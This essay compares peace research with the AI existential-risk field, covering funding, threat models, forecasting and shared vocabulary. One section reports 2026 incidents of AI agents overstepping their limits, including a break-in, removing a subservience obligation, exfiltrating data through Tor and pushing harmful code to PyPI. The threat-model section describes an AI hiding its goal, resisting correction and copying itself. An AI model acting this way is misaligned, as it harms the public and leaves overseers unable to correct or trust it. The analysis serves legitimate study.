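The largest donor to AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its article *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, as much as in all of 2025.

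Some of the individual grants are larger than the budget of any peace institute. Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research under the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million. The grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. Redwood's grant is about three times SIPRI's income per year. This comparison is fairer than one between SIPRI and Coefficient Giving's total spending, but it is imperfect because technical laboratories also have to buy expensive computing power.

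Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In its 2025 round the fund recommended $34.33 million in grants, well above its estimate of $10–20 million (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). Many of the grants were matching pledges, under which an organisation gets the money only as it raises more from others. To collect all of a $600,000 pledge, it must raise $200,000 at a matching rate of 3, or $1.2 million at a rate of 0.5. Applicants who accepted such a pledge got a better score. The fund hopes that matching will make organisations less dependent on a single rich person.

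The Future of Life Institute is both a campaigning organisation and a donor. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the institute digital coins then worth about $665 million. At that value, the gift would fund SIPRI for more than fifty years.

Fortunes of this kind can also vanish. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX started a Future Fund in February 2022 and hoped to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year, much of it to reduce catastrophic risks. By September it had committed about $160 million. In November customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, which FTX could not repay because it had misused them. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and the company filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some organisations lost money they had planned to spend, and others had to return money they had already received. Effective Ventures, a group of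 charities at the centre of effective altruism, later agreed to return about $27 million. The Future Fund had listed relations between great powers among its interests, so peace researchers may also have lost a possible donor, though few of them had heard of it. A week after the bankruptcy, the EU approved the SIPRI project for about one-ninetieth of what the Future Fund had committed.

The next large donations may come from shares in AI companies. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI held about a quarter of the company in October 2025, and promised $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI. Much less is known about how much recipients have received. In the late summer of 2026, Coefficient Giving still described the money as a "potential wave" and said it was unclear how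 much would arrive, or when. It has increased its own giving partly so that organisations can hire and plan now, and use the new money well if it comes.

### Speed and conditions

The two kinds of funder also differ in how quickly they decide. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman twelve days after the first conversation. Tsimerman wants to found an institute that draws top mathematicians into AI safety. The Council of the EU took more than four times as long to give the UN office three more months to spend money it already had. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs the active approval of one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, Longview Philanthropy promises donors to its pooled fund for reducing catastrophic risks that its staff can act on urgent opportunities "within days".

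The comparison is a little unfair to the EU. The member states adopted the original decision only 23 days after receiving the plan. Most of the delay in public funding comes earlier, when officials and institutes work out a plan that 27 governments can accept. A public body also has to consider visas and equal treatment of regions, which a private donor can ignore.

Private donors usually attach fewer conditions. Tallinn has given about $1.1 million to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, as "general support", which the institute can spend on salaries, rent, or subjects that come up after the money arrives. SIPRI gets that freedom only from its core grant. Coefficient Giving encourages its best grantees to propose larger budgets and says a shortage of staff time limits its giving, whereas SIPRI has plenty of staff with ideas but not enough money to keep them.

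Private donors also have short horizons. Coefficient Giving has a team that plans for transformative AI to arrive within the next few years, and much of its hurry comes from that forecast. A donor who thinks the decisive events may come before 2030 would be hard to persuade to fund a twenty-year dataset on mediation. A foreign ministry might turn down the same dataset because of the war in Ukraine.

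### Money that crosses between the fields

The Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm comes closest to belonging to both fields. László Szombatfalvy, a Hungarian refugee who had become rich on the Swedish stock market, founded it in 2012 to encourage better ways of managing global risks. In 2015 it published a report on twelve risks to civilisation, including AI, nuclear war and climate change, produced with Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Three years later it gave $1.8 million in prizes for new models of global governance. Its 2026 risk report has a chapter from SIPRI, Sweden's main peace institute. This small foundation worked with Bostrom's colleagues and SIPRI at different times and on different publications, so the two groups did not necessarily have to deal with each other. The foundation does not appear on SIPRI's list of donors for 2023.

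That list names no AI risk donor either, though it groups some donors together. Coefficient Giving, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute have made no known large grants to SIPRI, PRIO, PRIF or IFSH. Smaller grants may exist, since a grant to a single project is easy to miss.

Donors in the effective altruism movement have at least considered funding peace research. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommends SIPRI to its members. In *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute*, Stephen Clare calls it a "safe bet" and explains that donors can restrict their gifts to work on competition between great powers. SIPRI had told the charity that its members could pay for research on questions that matter from a long-term perspective. This doesn't show that SIPRI received any grants, but it does show that the institute was willing to take such money. Clare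 also writes that SIPRI was one of the few international, non-profit institutes for peace and conflict research that Founders Pledge had found. The field has dozens of institutes, which suggests that the charity had not explored it very far. Clare later became a lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so at least one person near the centre of AI safety has known SIPRI's work for years.

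Donors concerned with catastrophic risk have given more money to security policy outside peace research. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University in Washington, whose first director had run a research agency for the American intelligence services. The European Leadership Network's *Current Funders* lists Longview Philanthropy alongside the German, Norwegian and British foreign ministries. The network, based in London, brings together former ministers, generals and diplomats to discuss European security, including nuclear weapons. Its past funders include the MacArthur Foundation, which was one of the largest private donors in nuclear policy before it left the field. Catastrophic-risk donors have begun to fill part of the gap it left.

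The Future of Life Institute has also given about $4 million for research on the effects of nuclear war, most of it to scientists who model smoke, climate and harvests. AI risk donors seem willing to fund work on war, but they look for it among American security experts, retired officials and natural scientists. Grantmakers tend to fund people they know or can easily judge, and few of them have met a peace researcher.

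The size of the grants might become an obstacle if AI risk funders supported peace research institutes. The $10 million that Coefficient Giving approved in twelve days equals about ten months of SIPRI's income and is more than three times its core grant. A grant that large would give a single American donor more influence at SIPRI than the Swedish parliament has.

### Can the researchers be independent?

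Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas examined how donors influence nuclear policy research in a 2022 article, *No such thing as a free donation?* They looked at who pays for leading foreign policy think tanks, and interviewed analysts and grant managers. Many of the think tanks took money from governments or companies with a stake in nuclear weapons. These funders may object to a text, but they seldom need to, because analysts who want the next grant can soften their conclusions in advance. Over the years, an institute may also come to hire people whose honest opinions suit its funders.

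Such critics could point to SIPRI's donors for 2023. Three nuclear-armed states, Britain, France and the United States (through its aid agency, USAID), together gave about 7 per cent of the listed money. The defence ministries of Australia and Taiwan gave smaller sums. Sweden, SIPRI's largest funder, joined NATO in 2024 and now relies on the alliance's nuclear deterrent. At IFSH, a German army officer works permanently on the research staff. The institute values this as a link to military practice, though an older kind of peace researcher might view it less favourably.

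Defenders of public funding can answer that SIPRI has more than thirty donors, publishes the amounts and could survive the loss of most of them. It also ranks the world's biggest arms exporters every year, and several of its funders are near the top. This is a good but incomplete answer, because publishing figures on arms sales is perhaps less risky than telling a NATO government that deterrence does not work. Interviews can show that analysts feel pressure, but not how much that pressure changes their published conclusions. Measuring that would require comparing the work of similar analysts with different funders, while allowing for the fact that funders choose people they already agree with.

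Pelopidas runs a research programme at Sciences Po in Paris that refuses money from anyone with a stake in the nuclear debate. It has relied on sources such as the European Research Council, so its money is still public, but scholars rather than ministries choose the projects. Peer reviewers are biased towards questions they already consider proper.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021) similarly argued that a small, unrepresentative group had built the field of existential risk around its own values, including the hope of a vast technological future, and that such a group should not decide for everybody which risks count. In an accompanying post, they wrote that some senior scholars feared losing funds from sources like Open Philanthropy if they criticised leading effective altruists. Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether the fear was justified. They wanted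 the movement to break up its big funding bodies and depend less on technology billionaires. FTX's collapse eleven months after the paper proved them right about the danger of relying on a few fortunes, but it did not necessarily show that critics risked losing their funding.

Several people in the movement replied that the paper had met resistance because reviewers found its arguments weak. Cremer and Kemp both worked at institutes that had taken money from the donors they were criticising, which suggests that the donors tolerated criticism, or at least did not check for it. Concentrated funding also has a practical defence, since two people who understand a subject can back a strange idea that a committee would reject, and nearly all ideas about existential risk from AI were strange when Bostrom founded his institute. But two people can also share a blind spot, and it is hard to see who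 in the present system would point it out to them.

Donors' shares in AI companies make the problem worse. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic. If the company's founders and staff become major donors, researchers who study whether AI development should slow down will depend on donations that are worth more if it speeds up. Tallinn also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so owning shares does not determine a donor's views. Egeland and Pelopidas would probably be less interested in Tallinn's views than in what young researchers avoid writing because they hope for a grant.

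## What each field fears and how it weighs the danger

The two fields would probably study different dangers even if they had the same funders. Peace researchers mostly fear what people and governments will do with AI, while the AI existential risk community fears what an AI system might do once people can no longer stop it. Both could happen, and one could lead to the other. But they would come about through different steps, so a reader can find one convincing and the other far-fetched.

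### A crisis that moves too fast

Suppose two rival states are in a border crisis, and both use AI to sort satellite images and intercepted messages. One side's system wrongly labels an exercise as preparation for an attack. The officers in charge have a few minutes to respond, so they trust the system and put missiles on alert. The other side's system detects the alert and recommends the same step. Neither system disobeys its operators, and people approve every decision, but they have less and less time to think, and after war breaks out nobody can say who chose to start it.

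Giovanardi (2024), in *AI for peace*, reviews the research on such dangers under three headings borrowed from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research: miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. Miscalculation happens when AI gives leaders a biased or faulty picture of events. Escalation can follow whether or not anyone intends it. Proliferation means that AI helps more states and groups get weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. Giovanardi also cites the political scientist Denise Garcia, who expects AI weapons to make wars easier to start and to widen the gap between countries that can afford them and countries that cannot. Garcia's moral worry is that targeting software reduces people to data for pattern matching. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, adds that AI systems now influence choices that only humans used to make.

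SIPRI (2025) warned that even AI outside nuclear systems could raise the risk of nuclear escalation, and said researchers had given this risk relatively little attention. If a navy used AI to track another country's submarines, for example, that country might fear losing its deterrent and keep its remaining missiles ready to fire.

AI could also lead to conflict more slowly, by worsening inequality. Boulanin and colleagues describe how automation could put many people out of work, which might cause unrest and strengthen more hostile political movements. AI companies also need lithium, cobalt, water and cheap labour to label data, and they get much of this from countries with weak protections for workers and land. People there may end up fighting over water, even if they never use AI themselves. A peace researcher would recognise this as structural violence turning into direct violence.

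All these causes are older than AI. Governments have always misread each other, and disputes over land fed civil wars before anyone mined cobalt for computers. AI makes these causes act faster or makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. The remedies are therefore familiar too, such as keeping a person in charge of the decision and agreeing on limits in advance. Peace researchers can study past cases for nearly every step in this causal chain, which is an advantage as long as AI does nothing unprecedented.

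### A system that people cannot correct

The existential risk story usually starts in a company in peacetime. Developers train a system by rewarding it for good results, but they can reward only what they can see, so it ends up with a goal that differs from the one they intended. Because the system is useful, they give it access to servers, money and other people's software. It works out that people would change it if they understood its goal, so it hides the goal and, where it can, stops them from interfering. By the time people notice, it has made copies of itself that nobody can remove. It then uses up energy and materials that people need to live.

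A machine would not need to hate people to wipe them out. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who thought the more likely danger was a machine that "doesn't care about us much either way" and kills everyone while pursuing something else.

Even people who work on loss of control disagree about what the term covers. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, found that some definitions require a superintelligent system and others only a capable one, and that some allow that people could regain control. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two scales, severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and divided them into three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can end it only with difficulty and perhaps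 at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough ability, access and permission to cause a disaster, and only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so the disaster does not always require a machine with a goal of its own. They give no probabilities, but they think it highly unlikely that society will never face such a threat. Their chart of threats includes large-scale war, alongside engineered pandemics and economic disruption. An arms control specialist could accept this account without holding any particular view about superintelligence.

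Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others go further and describe a danger that doesn't involve a rebellious machine. In "gradual disempowerment", people lose influence over several parts of society until they control very little. Stix and colleagues left disempowerment out of their scheme because it was too uncertain. A reader of Galtung would probably find disempowerment the easiest version of the danger to follow, since no single actor does the harm.

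The two fields differ most over whether an obedient AI would be safe. A system that always did what its owner wanted would remove alignment researchers' main fear, but peace researchers would still worry that a general could use it to start a war. Peace researchers might be content to restrict military AI and leave civilian products to other regulators, but existential risk scenarios usually begin with a civilian product.

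### Both stories on one grid

Boulanin and colleagues at SIPRI wrote about civilian AI, so they had to cover both accounts of the danger. They sort risks by cause into misuse, accident and structure, a scheme that Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe set out in 2019. Dafoe directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at the time, so SIPRI's scheme came from the AI existential risk community.

Misuse means that someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm that its makers did not want. Just before Slovakia's 2023 election, for example, someone released fake audio of a pro-European candidate discussing electoral fraud. Accidents are harms that nobody intended, including those from technology that works as it should, such as the combustion engine's contribution to global warming. Structural risks come from AI's effect on society as a whole. This meaning of "structural" is close to Galtung's but not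 the same.

Superintelligence that escapes human control falls under accidents, alongside chatbots that make things up and self-driving cars that crash. The label fits in that nobody intends the result. But the existential risk community worries about a system that, unlike a car with faulty brakes, does something like hiding its faults from the people who inspect it.

Boulanin and colleagues write that until very recently few people considered this scenario realistic, but that recent advances "changed the equation", and they mention the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's warnings. They also call loss of control to superintelligence "highly contested" and report that many people in AI find it highly implausible and a distraction from more urgent risks. Their note citing Yudkowsky and Soares also lists the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's review of the book and an article by two critics who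 want less "end-of-humanity hype".

The grid also separates known risks from speculative ones. Misuse is a known risk because people have already misused AI. When SIPRI and the UN polled a small group of experts, 14 out of 15 gave their highest score for concern to the political misuse of AI. Nine out of 15 did so for cyberattacks, but only one out of 14 for physical attacks. The poll did not ask about loss of control. In discussion, the experts were much more divided over accidents and structural risks than over misuse, because these scenarios depend on guesses about future AI and on longer chains of causes.

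Boulanin and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to "familiarity bias". AI researchers stress what a new model can do, while specialists in a field compare it with earlier technologies that were supposed to change everything. On biological weapons, for instance, AI researchers worry that a model could explain how to make a pathogen. Biosecurity experts reply that an attacker also needs money and skill, and that past state programmes found the work neither easy nor cheap. A similar bias probably affects the two fields compared here, because arms control specialists have heard many predictions about revolutionary weapons, while AI researchers have seen AI advance faster than many confident forecasts.

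According to Boulanin and colleagues, the fear of superintelligence assumes that AI will keep improving as fast as it has lately, and fears about AI's wider social effects assume that people will adopt it very quickly. In 2025, sceptics such as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, expected progress to slow as companies ran short of training data and computing power. That objection is now weak, because AI kept improving quickly in 2026. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that laws, habits and organisations will slow adoption and spread AI's effects over decades. Better models do not refute this second objection.

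Boulanin and colleagues propose "responsible innovation" as a remedy for every box in the grid. Developers would look for possible harms before release and change the design to prevent them. This would help with many accidents and some misuse. It would help less against a government that wants a dangerous system, or against a system that behaves well only while people are testing it. These are the cases that each field fears most.

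### Two German reports

German peace researchers have mostly focused on the present and the near future. The CNTR Monitor is a yearly volume on technology and arms control from PRIF and the universities of Darmstadt and Giessen, and the German foreign ministry funds the research group behind it. PRIF (2025) said the 2025 edition, on AI and global security, would examine how AI works in existing systems rather than long-term doomsday scenarios. Its topics included AI that selects military targets, easier routes to chemical and biological weapons, the race for computer chips, and AI that could help verify treaties.

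One of the editors, the physicist Malte Göttsche, said that gloomy visions of fully automated war often dominate discussion of AI. He did not mention extinction caused by an uncontrolled AI system, apparently because it seemed too remote even to reject. Yet the same volume covers research on mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells. Nobody had made such an organism, but biologists were discussing the danger because it might be catastrophic and hard to reverse. The editors were evidently willing to consider a hypothetical disaster if natural scientists could describe how it would happen.

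PRIF, IFSH and two other German institutes also publish a yearly Peace Report, the Friedensgutachten. Its technology chapter, *Risiken und Chancen neuer Technologien* (2026), presents AI more as an amplifier of rivalry between powers than as neutral progress. A few countries and companies own most of the chips, data and energy. Armed forces can use civilian software with little change, and export controls work badly because software is so easy to copy. The chapter notes that fully autonomous weapons have been technically possible for years but that armed forces have made only limited use of them. It credits this partly to the international debate since 2014. It does not include a scenario in which people lose control of AI in general.

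The difference in threat models leads to different advice. The Friedensgutachten recommends that Germany and Europe build up their own AI research, chips and computing power, so that they depend less on the United States and China. This is sensible to someone who fears dependence and domination, but someone who fears that competing developers will skimp on safety may see it as adding another competitor. The chapter's advice on biology would be familiar to both camps. It reports that experts want controls on training data, limits on computing power, compulsory risk checks before use, and restricted access for AI tools that design proteins. AI safety researchers have proposed much the same controls for frontier AI.

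Scholars outside Germany have drawn similar limits. In their introduction to a special issue on AI and the decision to go to war, Erskine and Miller (2026) said that their focus was on existing technologies. This is a defensible way to keep research close to evidence, but it means that researchers notice a new danger only after the technology exists.

### Agents that ignored their instructions

In 2026, AI companies and a government institute reported a series of cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, did harmful things nobody had asked for. The best known, according to *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson, 2026), is an OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI began publishing such cases under a new disclosure framework. In one of the first six, an agent removed an "obligation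 to be subservient", according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). Four more followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of them critical but took months to discover and disclose them.

Britain's AI Security Institute had this problem in its own tests. On 28 July its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute says staff began investigating within minutes, found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real public software project, and stopped the tests. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, and stressed that the public does not get models in this state. Out-Law's *UK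 security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions by two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute knew of no real-world harm.

Anthropic investigated incidents with its own models and found two recurring faults. The models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were reckless, which the company defines as a willingness to do harm "in the narrow pursuit of a task". Anthropic was most concerned about a case in which Mythos 5 worked hard to get harmful code onto PyPI, a public site where Python programmers download software packages.

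These cases make it hard to keep calling the whole loss-of-control story speculative. Its early steps have already happened. Capable systems with wide access have taken harmful actions against their developers' wishes, and some went unnoticed for months. These actions count as known accidents on SIPRI's grid. The later steps, in which a system gathers power and people cannot take it back, are still speculative. The July incident counts as a deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale because staff contained it quickly.

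The cases are also open to dispute. A sceptic can say that an agent that does damage while pursuing its assigned task is a badly tested product, and that careful engineers will fix it. But Bostrom's paperclip machine was also just pursuing its assigned task, and this kind of recklessness fits his prediction on a small scale. The cases do not show that the recklessness will grow with ability, though companies can measure whether it does.

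Peace researchers have their own reason to follow these cases. Boulanin and colleagues were already worried that a large cyber incident could set off public demands to blame and punish another state. If an agent broke into a foreign ministry during a crisis, its owners might not know, and the ministry would have little reason to believe their denials. To be fair to the German institutes, the CNTR Monitor came out in November 2025, and the Friedensgutachten was written before most of the incidents became public.

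### Forecasts that events can correct

Both fields try to quantify danger. Quantitative peace researchers predict deaths and then count them. VIEWS, the system that Håvard Hegre leads, uses data on past violence, political institutions, social and economic conditions, climate and geography. *ViEWS*, the original article on the system, describes how it combines the results of several models, each built around one theme from conflict research. Every month, the system forecasts deaths in conflicts that involve a state, for each month up to three years ahead. It makes these forecasts for countries and, in some regions, for squares of land about 55 kilometres wide.

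In December 2025, PRIO (2025) published its forecasts for 2026. For the three deadliest conflicts on the list, the central estimates compare as follows with the battle deaths already on record for 2025:

| Place | Recorded so far in 2025 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 59,600 | 28,300 |
| Palestine/Israel | about 14,000 | 7,700 |
| Sudan | about 7,200 | 4,300 |

All three forecasts were far below the recorded deaths, partly because of the October 2025 ceasefire in Gaza's case. The model allows for the chance that a war ends, and PRIO says its forecasts tend to be conservative. The system correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. Counts of past deaths are also uncertain. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) later put the full-year toll of the war between Russia and Ukraine in 2025 at 94,700 or more.

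A single estimate also hides the most important kind of danger, a small chance of many deaths. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a place with a 1 per cent chance of 120 deaths and a 99 per cent chance of none, which makes the expected number 1.2. A place with an 80 per cent chance of one death and a 20 per cent chance of two has the same expected number, but the two places need different planning. The VIEWS team therefore asked 13 teams of researchers to submit whole probability distributions for July 2024 to June 2025 before that period began, and scored them against what happened.

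The main score, on which lower is better, rewards forecasters for being close and for being honest about their uncertainty:

score = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

Here y is the number of people who died, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E means the average over many draws. The first term penalizes distance from y, and the second reduces that penalty when the forecast is spread out.

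Suppose that, for the place with a 1 per cent chance of 120 deaths, one forecaster states that chance every month and another always predicts zero. In a quiet month, the always-zero forecast scores a perfect 0 and the 1 per cent forecast scores 1.2 − 1.188, or 0.012. If the violence comes, the always-zero forecast scores 120 and the 1 per cent forecast about 117.6. Over 100 months with one outbreak, the totals are 120 for the always-zero forecast and 118.8 for the 1 per cent forecast. The better forecaster wins narrowly, but there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 months pass without any outbreak, in which case the worse forecaster wins. It therefore takes many cases to find out whether a forecaster's 1 per cent is accurate, and VIEWS has them because it covers thousands of squares every month.

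Prediction is still hard. About 99 per cent of the monthly observations for these squares are zeros, so always predicting zero does well. In tests on 2018, the best model in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) scored 0.130, where lower is better. Always predicting zero scored 0.144, so the model improved on it by about 10 per cent. A forecast built on the last observed death toll scored 0.386. When the VIEWS team later scored the real forecasts, that paper's team ranked first for the squares. In an earlier competition, a model that predicted no change beat most of the sophisticated ones, which were bad at predicting new wars in peaceful places. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares forecasts for the border between Kenya and Somalia in early 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares, a rival model predicted this in 8, and it happened in 7. The comparison covers only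 one border, which the rival model's creators chose.

VIEWS, a conflict forecasting system, can improve because its forecasts can be checked against what happens. It has little to offer on human extinction, which has no past cases to check forecasts against. It forecasts deaths in conflicts that involve a state, so a runaway AI system would show up in its data only after governments had started to fight.

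### Probabilities that come from asking people

Researchers estimate the risk of catastrophe from AI by asking experts. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 gave a probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. People who attend events on the subject are mostly worried already, and visitors to one at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5 per cent when they answered a similar question beforehand.

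Prominent people have given figures too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, and an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization". They may not have been describing the same event. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), language models answer the 2023 survey question with 10 per cent, though this probably reflects what people have written more than the actual risk.

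The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that two ways of asking when machines will do all human work produced median dates more than 69 years apart. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objected to the framing of the extinction question. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies that it asked about such outcomes in four different wordings, and that the median was 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the other. This is a good answer to the charge that one loaded phrase created the result, but nobody has had a chance to practise forecasting the fate of humanity, and the reply does not show that AI researchers are good at it.

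Definitions of catastrophe vary even more. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. But a loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, and a bad cyberattack could cause that without killing anyone.

The best recent figures come from a panel that uses a strict definition and separates two possible futures. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. These are the experts' median answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026):

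| Progress in AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Under rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk of such a catastrophe to AI. Some forecasters said that AI was becoming part of every route to disaster, while others thought the routes without it were still serious. The figures therefore cover more than loss of control, and may include a war that AI helped to start, which is what peace researchers fear.

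The panel also asked about nearer-term outcomes, such as losses from cybercrime, and those forecasts can be checked later. Someone who predicts these losses well may still be unable to predict extinction, but a poor record on them would be a reason to doubt that person's extinction forecasts.

Careful people reach very different estimates of the danger partly because modest disagreements about each step towards catastrophe compound. Suppose there are five steps, each of which can happen only if the previous one has. Someone who gives each step a 60 per cent chance would put the chance of catastrophe at 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. At 90 per cent a step, the result is 59 per cent, and at 30 per cent it is 0.24 per cent. The incidents of 2026 are evidence only about the early steps.

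### What a one per cent chance is worth

The world has about 8.3 billion people, so a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone amounts to 83 million expected deaths. Uppsala University counted about 244,600 people killed in organised violence in 2025, one of the worst years since the Rwandan genocide. At that rate, 83 million deaths would take 339 years.

That comparison sets a risk spread over many years against the deaths of a single year. If the 1 per cent covers the next 75 years, it amounts to about 1.1 million expected deaths a year, or 4.5 times the toll of 2025. Violence at the 2025 level would kill about 18 million people over the same period. Ordinary war would have the higher expected death toll only if the chance of extinction were below 0.22 per cent, and the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave something like extinction a probability more than twenty times that. Many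 people in the AI existential risk community find this decisive. They can concede that the 1 per cent is rough, since the conclusion would hold even if the error were large. They would add that the calculation excludes everyone who might otherwise be born later.

The sum still understates the danger of war, because it compares a small chance of an enormous AI disaster with a count of people who have already died in wars. A fair comparison would include the chance of a much larger war. A 1 per cent chance of a nuclear war that kills a billion people would add 10 million expected deaths. Uppsala's count also excludes people who die of hunger and disease because of a war, and the deaths that Galtung attributed to structural violence. Nor does the sum measure how much anyone can reduce either danger. A 10 per cent cut in a 1 per cent risk would save 8.3 million lives in expectation, but no one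 knows how to tell whether a research grant has achieved such a cut.

A quantitative peace researcher has a more basic objection, which Rapoport raised against the nuclear strategists. When VIEWS gives a 1 per cent chance of heavy fighting, anyone can collect a few thousand such forecasts and check whether heavy fighting followed about once in a hundred times. Nobody can check a 1 per cent chance of extinction this way. If someone prefers 0.01 per cent, the expected deaths fall to 830,000, fewer than in four years of violence like that of 2025. No past record can show which estimate is right, so the conclusion depends on a number that somebody chose. The method would also favour whoever imagines the largest disaster, because multiplying by eight billion makes almost any small probability look urgent.

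Defenders of probability estimates reply that an unprecedented event has no frequency, and that human extinction can never have one because nobody would survive to record it. Kahn's answer to the critics of nuclear strategy also applies here, because a government that decides how much to spend on the danger is acting as if it had some probability in mind, so it may as well state that probability.

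Peace researchers accept this reasoning about nuclear weapons. No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, yet SIPRI has spent sixty years studying how to prevent one. That record does not show that the risk is low. If an event has not happened in n independent years, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that its annual probability is below about 3/n. Eighty years without nuclear war are therefore compatible with an annual risk of nearly 4 per cent.

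Arms control specialists do not need a frequency to judge the danger of nuclear war, because they know how one would happen. The warheads exist, tests have shown what they do, and false alarms have shown how a crisis might begin. The case for existential risk from AI has no evidence as solid for its last steps, so a sceptic can still reasonably give those steps a low probability. But this argument is about mechanisms, so people from both fields could examine it step by step without first agreeing on what a probability is.

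## Shared words with different meanings

People in peace research and AI existential risk often mean different things by the same words, which prevents them from examining a mechanism together. Both fields write about control, security and arms races, so a paper from one looks readable to someone from the other. Readers may look up an unfamiliar term like "reward hacking", but they are unlikely to look up a common word like "control", so they can miss that the other field uses it differently.

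The table gives the usual meanings, but usage varies within both fields. For example, researchers at AI governance institutes often use these words as an arms control specialist would.

| Word | In peace research | In the AI existential risk community |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking whether a government keeps an agreement | Often, proving that a program meets its specification |
| Control | A person decides on the use of force | People can correct or stop an AI system |
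| Arms race | Rivals keep adding weapons in response to each other | Developers hurry to be first with a decisive technology |
| Structural | Social arrangements harm people | Incentives make a disaster more likely |
| Security | For the critical wing, a claim that justifies unusual powers | Lasting safety from catastrophe, or protection against theft and hacking |
| Existential | For the critical wing, a way of presenting a threat | The size of a possible loss |

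### Words that a definition can fix

In arms control, verification means checking on governments that might cheat. A United Nations expert group wrote in 1995 that its purpose is "an informed judgement as to whether a party is complying with its obligations". Computer scientists more often use the word to mean a mathematical proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes a system that supplies "an auditable proof certificate that the AI satisfies the safety specification". When an engineer says that nobody can verify a large language model, a diplomat may wrongly conclude that no treaty on such models could work. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and measure its power supply without understanding the model.

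"Control" causes more confusion, because both fields talk about "human control". Campaigners against autonomous weapons want "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. Roughly, they mean that a person makes an informed decision about an attack and answers for it. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, warned in Venice in 2024 of "loss of human control" over AI itself. Either kind of control can exist without the other. A drone that picks its own targets, hits only what its builders specified and shuts down on command might satisfy an alignment researcher but would appal a campaigner. An officer who approves every strike on the advice of a model with hidden goals has control over the attacks but not over the model. A treaty could therefore secure human control of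 weapons and still do little to prevent loss of control over AI.

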